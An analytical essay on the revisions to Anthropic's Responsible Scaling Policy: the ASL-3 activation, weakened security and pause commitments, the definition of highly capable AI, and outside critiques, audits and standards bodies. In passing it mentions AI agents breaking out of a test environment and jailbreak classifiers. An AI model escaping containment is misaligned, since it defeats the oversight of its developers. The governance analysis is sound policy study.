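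Anthropic put ASL-3 into practice in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its model's risk was low, though it had not established that the model was dangerous. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the work of protecting the model against jailbreaks. Engineers had to connect *classifiers*, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, to the systems that serve customers, and keep them running cheaply. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure that partners selling the model ran the same checks. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the later rewrite, believes the company would not have achieved this level of protection without something very much like the policy, but he is less sure that the protection was worth all the effort.

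The security part went less smoothly because people at Anthropic disagreed about what it required. Some thought even technically skilled employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, while others thought it required less. Version 2.2 settled this by excluding sophisticated insiders from the security requirement, and it took effect in the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3. Anthropic said the threats in question did not depend much on theft by insiders. That may be right, but an outside standards body would probably have faced more questions about narrowing a requirement just before it applied.

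### Numbers that did not last

Anthropic had already removed several details from the policy in October 2024, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The first version required testers to use 1% of a model's training compute to draw out its abilities, and to leave a sixfold safety margin below each threshold. Version 2.0 replaced both numbers with general requirements, because new research could make a specific method outdated and nobody knew how large the margin should be.

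Anthropic also reduced how often it required a full assessment, from every three months of accumulated improvements in the original policy to every six in version 2.0. The shorter interval had made teams prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. This is a common problem with detailed rules, because people focus on meeting a number that anyone can check and put less effort into work that is harder to measure.

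In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. It said keeping the commitment would add "unnecessary complexity", since dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in steps that match the levels. Complexity therefore explains some of the revisions, and Anthropic's reasons are plausible. None of these changes removed the duty to pause.

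### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) changed much more. It separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and moved several of its former commitments to the second group. The table compares the policy before the rewrite with the version in force from July 2026:

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
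|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards not ready | Use equivalent temporary measures, or withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of comparable models | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Protection of weights against state attackers | Required once AI dramatically speeds up AI progress | Recommended to the industry; Anthropic plans research projects on security |
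| Risks from AI that automates research | Show that the risks are acceptable, starting with AI that can replace a junior researcher | "Strong argument" recommended to the industry, at a higher threshold |
| Share of staff working on security | Roughly 5–10% expected under ASL-3 | No figure |
| Public reports | Summaries when Anthropic deploys a model | Full risk report every three to six months, including some internal models |
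| Outside review | Yearly check of procedures | Yearly check of procedures; review of risk reports in limited cases |

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and added a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals. These are not "hard commitments", but Anthropic will grade its own progress on them. The new policy mostly changed what happens when Anthropic falls short. It is about as long as the old one, so the rewrite did not simplify the policy the way LDAP simplified X.500.

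Anthropic must still delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning AI that can largely automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

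If Anthropic has no lead, a single careless rival is enough to release it from its duty to delay a highly capable model. For example, Anthropic and two rivals might all be about to build such a model, with strong safeguards in preparation at Anthropic and one rival but almost none at the other. Anthropic would then have no duty to delay, because it has no lead and not every competitor is careful. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, and a revision in April 2026 made this explicit, but it does not promise to pause.

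### A threshold that is hard to write down

The definition of "highly capable" determines when these duties apply, and Anthropic has had trouble settling it. Version 2.2 set a threshold for AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years of progress in one would mean growth of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

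Version 3.4 gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for AI progress to double in speed, provided that automated research plausibly caused much of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

The July revision also addressed the case where AI systems doing research make a very large difference but only keep progress from slowing. For example, progress might have fallen from ninefold to fourfold a year without them, but stay at ninefold with them. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because progress might continue at the same rate. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

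This is a reasonable decision about a hard question, but the people who made it work for the company that the threshold would constrain. An outsider would also struggle to check the result, because it depends on an estimate of how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite when it announced version 3.0. The first was that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

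The ambiguity mattered because the policy was also meant to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would alarm governments and competitors into acting, but a company that is unsure whether its model has crossed one makes a weak case for expensive rules. The second reason was that the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation, which made the first problem worse.

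The third reason was that Anthropic might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. The company cited a report by the research organisation RAND that ranks security for model weights in levels. According to RAND, the top level, SL5, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky adds that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. Declaring that a model had crossed one could have forced the company to stop, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

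Decoupling in management standards has a similar cause. A severe penalty for admitting a problem encourages people not to find it, unless someone else checks. Anthropic addressed this by reducing the penalty. An outside body could instead have decided whether a model had crossed the threshold, but few organisations could have done so, and the evidence would have been just as ambiguous for them.

### Complexity, infeasibility or competition?

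Competition best explains the February rewrite. In its introduction to the new policy, Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which the least careful developers set the pace if careful ones pause while others continue. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", as quoted by Futurism. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

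Infeasibility is harder to separate from competition than Anthropic's announcement suggests. The RAND quotation concerns SL5, but Anthropic now recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for the most capable models, and the impossibility of SL5 is a weak argument against committing to SL4. Karnofsky argues more precisely that there is no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers in the time available, except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. If he is right, the requirement was infeasible only for a company that also wanted to keep up with its competitors.

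The collective-action argument is stronger for some risks than for others. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and a terrorist will use whichever one helps him. If four companies have safeguards that stop him, he will use the fifth company's model, so those safeguards achieve little until the fifth company adds its own.

Other safeguards work even if nobody else adopts them. A developer that stops its own agents from breaking out of a test has prevented an incident, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic would reply that a company that falls behind also loses its influence over the industry and its ability to do safety research. This could be true, but the same argument would justify weakening almost any safeguard that slows a company down, and nobody outside the company can easily measure how much influence it would lose by delaying.

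Complexity played a smaller part. Anthropic called fixed lists of future controls "overly rigid" and said in the announcement that it had left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined. Those levels had the same weakness as exported templates in C++, because the drafters committed to something nobody had yet built. The policy specified ASL-3 in some detail, and although that standard was demanding, Anthropic implemented it and says the cost was reasonable.

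### How outsiders judged the change

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, at first viewed the rewrite rather negatively. Their main worry was that a company without a duty to pause is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then defends the release will not have the same effect.

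In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund became more positive about the policy after studying it more closely. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the footnote meant that its commitments had been conditional all along. They preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would break. They also valued the risk reports, because models can be dangerous while a company is still using them only internally.

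Anthropic's old policy began with strong safeguards, which the company could lower if others did not follow. The new one begins with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will raise if others do or if it has a clear lead. The two policies could in theory lead to the same result, but the burden of proof has moved. Anthropic used to have to justify an exception, and now somebody has to show that the conditions for stronger action have been met.

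Revising the policy also reduces trust. Many people had understood the pause as binding, and according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic did not correct them. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for this impression, but he thinks people should judge each revision on its merits and not treat the policy as a "sacred cow". That is fair to a company learning from experience, but a commitment is useful to outsiders mainly because it holds when the company would prefer to break it. They can rely on it much less if the company can revise it whenever the drawbacks become clear.

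Williams and Freund also worry that other companies may copy only part of Anthropic's change. Eleven have published similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's, and some may now drop commitments without adding any new reports. Karnofsky hopes they will copy the whole package. He doubts that such a policy would make any frontier developer pause alone for long, so he sees little loss in developers admitting that it wouldn't.

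OpenAI dealt with the same problem differently in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It kept its thresholds and required safeguards, but allowed itself to adjust the requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it acknowledged the change publicly. This resembles the footnote in Anthropic's old policy, and has the advantage of making any use of the exception visible. Karnofsky considered keeping Anthropic's footnote for such a case, but feared that using it would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that they could drop their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

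### Do companies keep specific commitments more often?

In 2023 the White House persuaded a group of AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including on safety testing and the protection of model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little above 50%.

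The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. But a company with excellent security and good reasons not to describe it gets the same score as one with no security. A company can also score well by publishing a policy that its staff ignore. Some of the 16, such as Adobe, do not train frontier models, so the commitments matter less for them.

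These scores cannot show whether companies keep specific promises more often than vague ones. Anthropic's record offers some evidence that they do. It implemented ASL-3, which had concrete criteria, and abandoned the commitments tied to levels it had never properly defined. However, it had specified ASL-3 in detail because that level was close and fairly well understood, which also made it easier to reach. Anthropic also abandoned some very specific commitments, such as the 1% rule for testing, because they turned out to be badly chosen.

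A better test would start by listing every commitment in the companies' published frameworks. Researchers who did not know the outcomes could grade how specific each commitment was, and others could then check whether the company had kept, changed or missed it. They would have to count commitments removed before their deadlines separately from those kept, because otherwise a company could get a perfect record by deleting any commitment it was about to miss.

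### A voluntary accord and a law on audits

The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 is short and unenforceable. Signing it required almost nothing of them, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they will do. An Illinois law takes the opposite approach and will require annual outside audits from 2028. An audit is more expensive than signing an accord, and it gives someone outside the company a reason to examine its conduct.

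An audit's usefulness depends on the standard the auditor applies. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review, but it checks only whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were safe. Under version 2.2 of the company's policy, a strict reviewer might have objected if Anthropic had trained a model without the required security. Under version 3.4, that reviewer would mostly check that the company had published its reports and kept its reporting channels open. If auditors measure each developer only against its own policy, a developer can make its audit easier to pass by weakening the policy.

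Suitable auditors are also hard to find. Anthropic wants reviewers who understand how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, do not depend on AI companies for their income and reputation, and have no financial interest in Anthropic, but it says no well-established organisations do this kind of work. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has had to approve the choice of reviewers and can request a review itself. A full review is otherwise compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that outside readers could not judge its conclusions.

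### Who should write the detailed rules?

An alternative to rules that companies can rewrite themselves is to have a standards body write them, as some people who work on AI safety have long proposed. They argue that regulators will probably rely on whatever standards exist, so safety researchers should help write them while they still can. They also argue that a standard can spread good practices from the leading companies to the rest of the industry. Sceptics reply that a standard seldom improves practices at the leading companies, which build the most dangerous models. It might even slow the most careful companies while careless ones ignore it, which is the objection Anthropic raised against its own commitments.

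Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* draws on 50 interviews with people who write, use or compete with AI standards, focusing on fairness in large language models. The interviewees thought well of the reputation and procedures of bodies like ISO, but few thought companies were adopting the resulting standards. Several felt overwhelmed by the number of documents from standards bodies, industry groups and government institutes.

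Speed was a particular concern because an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. A committee that started a 36-month project when Anthropic published its first policy would have finished in September 2026, after Anthropic had revised the policy eight times. Including more people can slow the work further, because newcomers reopen questions that the others had nearly settled.

Participation in standards-setting is unequal. One interviewee contrasted well-paid company representatives who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Some frontier developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent. They have little incentive to take part because their models, unlike computers on a network, work without a shared standard.

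Fairness also raises questions that engineers cannot settle. Under an American rule of thumb, a selection rate below four-fifths of the most favoured group's rate is a sign of possible discrimination. If an employer selects 50 of 100 male applicants, it would pass by selecting 41 of 100 female applicants (82% of the men's rate) but not 39 (78%). One interviewee said a system built to a standard based on this rule would be illegal in the UK.

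Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should deal with "trailing-edge" issues, on which experts already largely agree, and write general standards for processes and management. Faster organisations, such as government AI safety institutes and industry groups, should write the technical specifications for new problems, including how to test the latest models. The two would work as partners; for example, a standard might require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities, while an institute publishes and updates the tests.

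They considered and rejected replacing the traditional bodies altogether, the way the IETF in effect replaced ISO for internet protocols. Companies have less reason to agree on strict safety rules than on protocols, so the established bodies' links to governments and certifiers are worth keeping.

The study's evidence comes from a single subject, and Roberts and Ziosi do not claim that it represents all of advanced AI. Disagreements over values probably cause less trouble for weapons risks, because almost everyone agrees that a model should not help someone start an epidemic. The argument about speed applies at least as strongly to these risks, because Anthropic's own laboratory studies could not keep up with its models.

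Under their division of labour, someone would still have to decide when a new test becomes compulsory. If the standard always referred to the institute's latest version, developers' requirements could change at any time, and the institute would in effect be writing the rules without the committee's procedures. If it named a fixed version, as the American health rules do with FHIR, the tests could be out of date within months. A regulator could set a short transition period for each new version, but this would work only if the institute had enough access to unreleased models to know what to test for.
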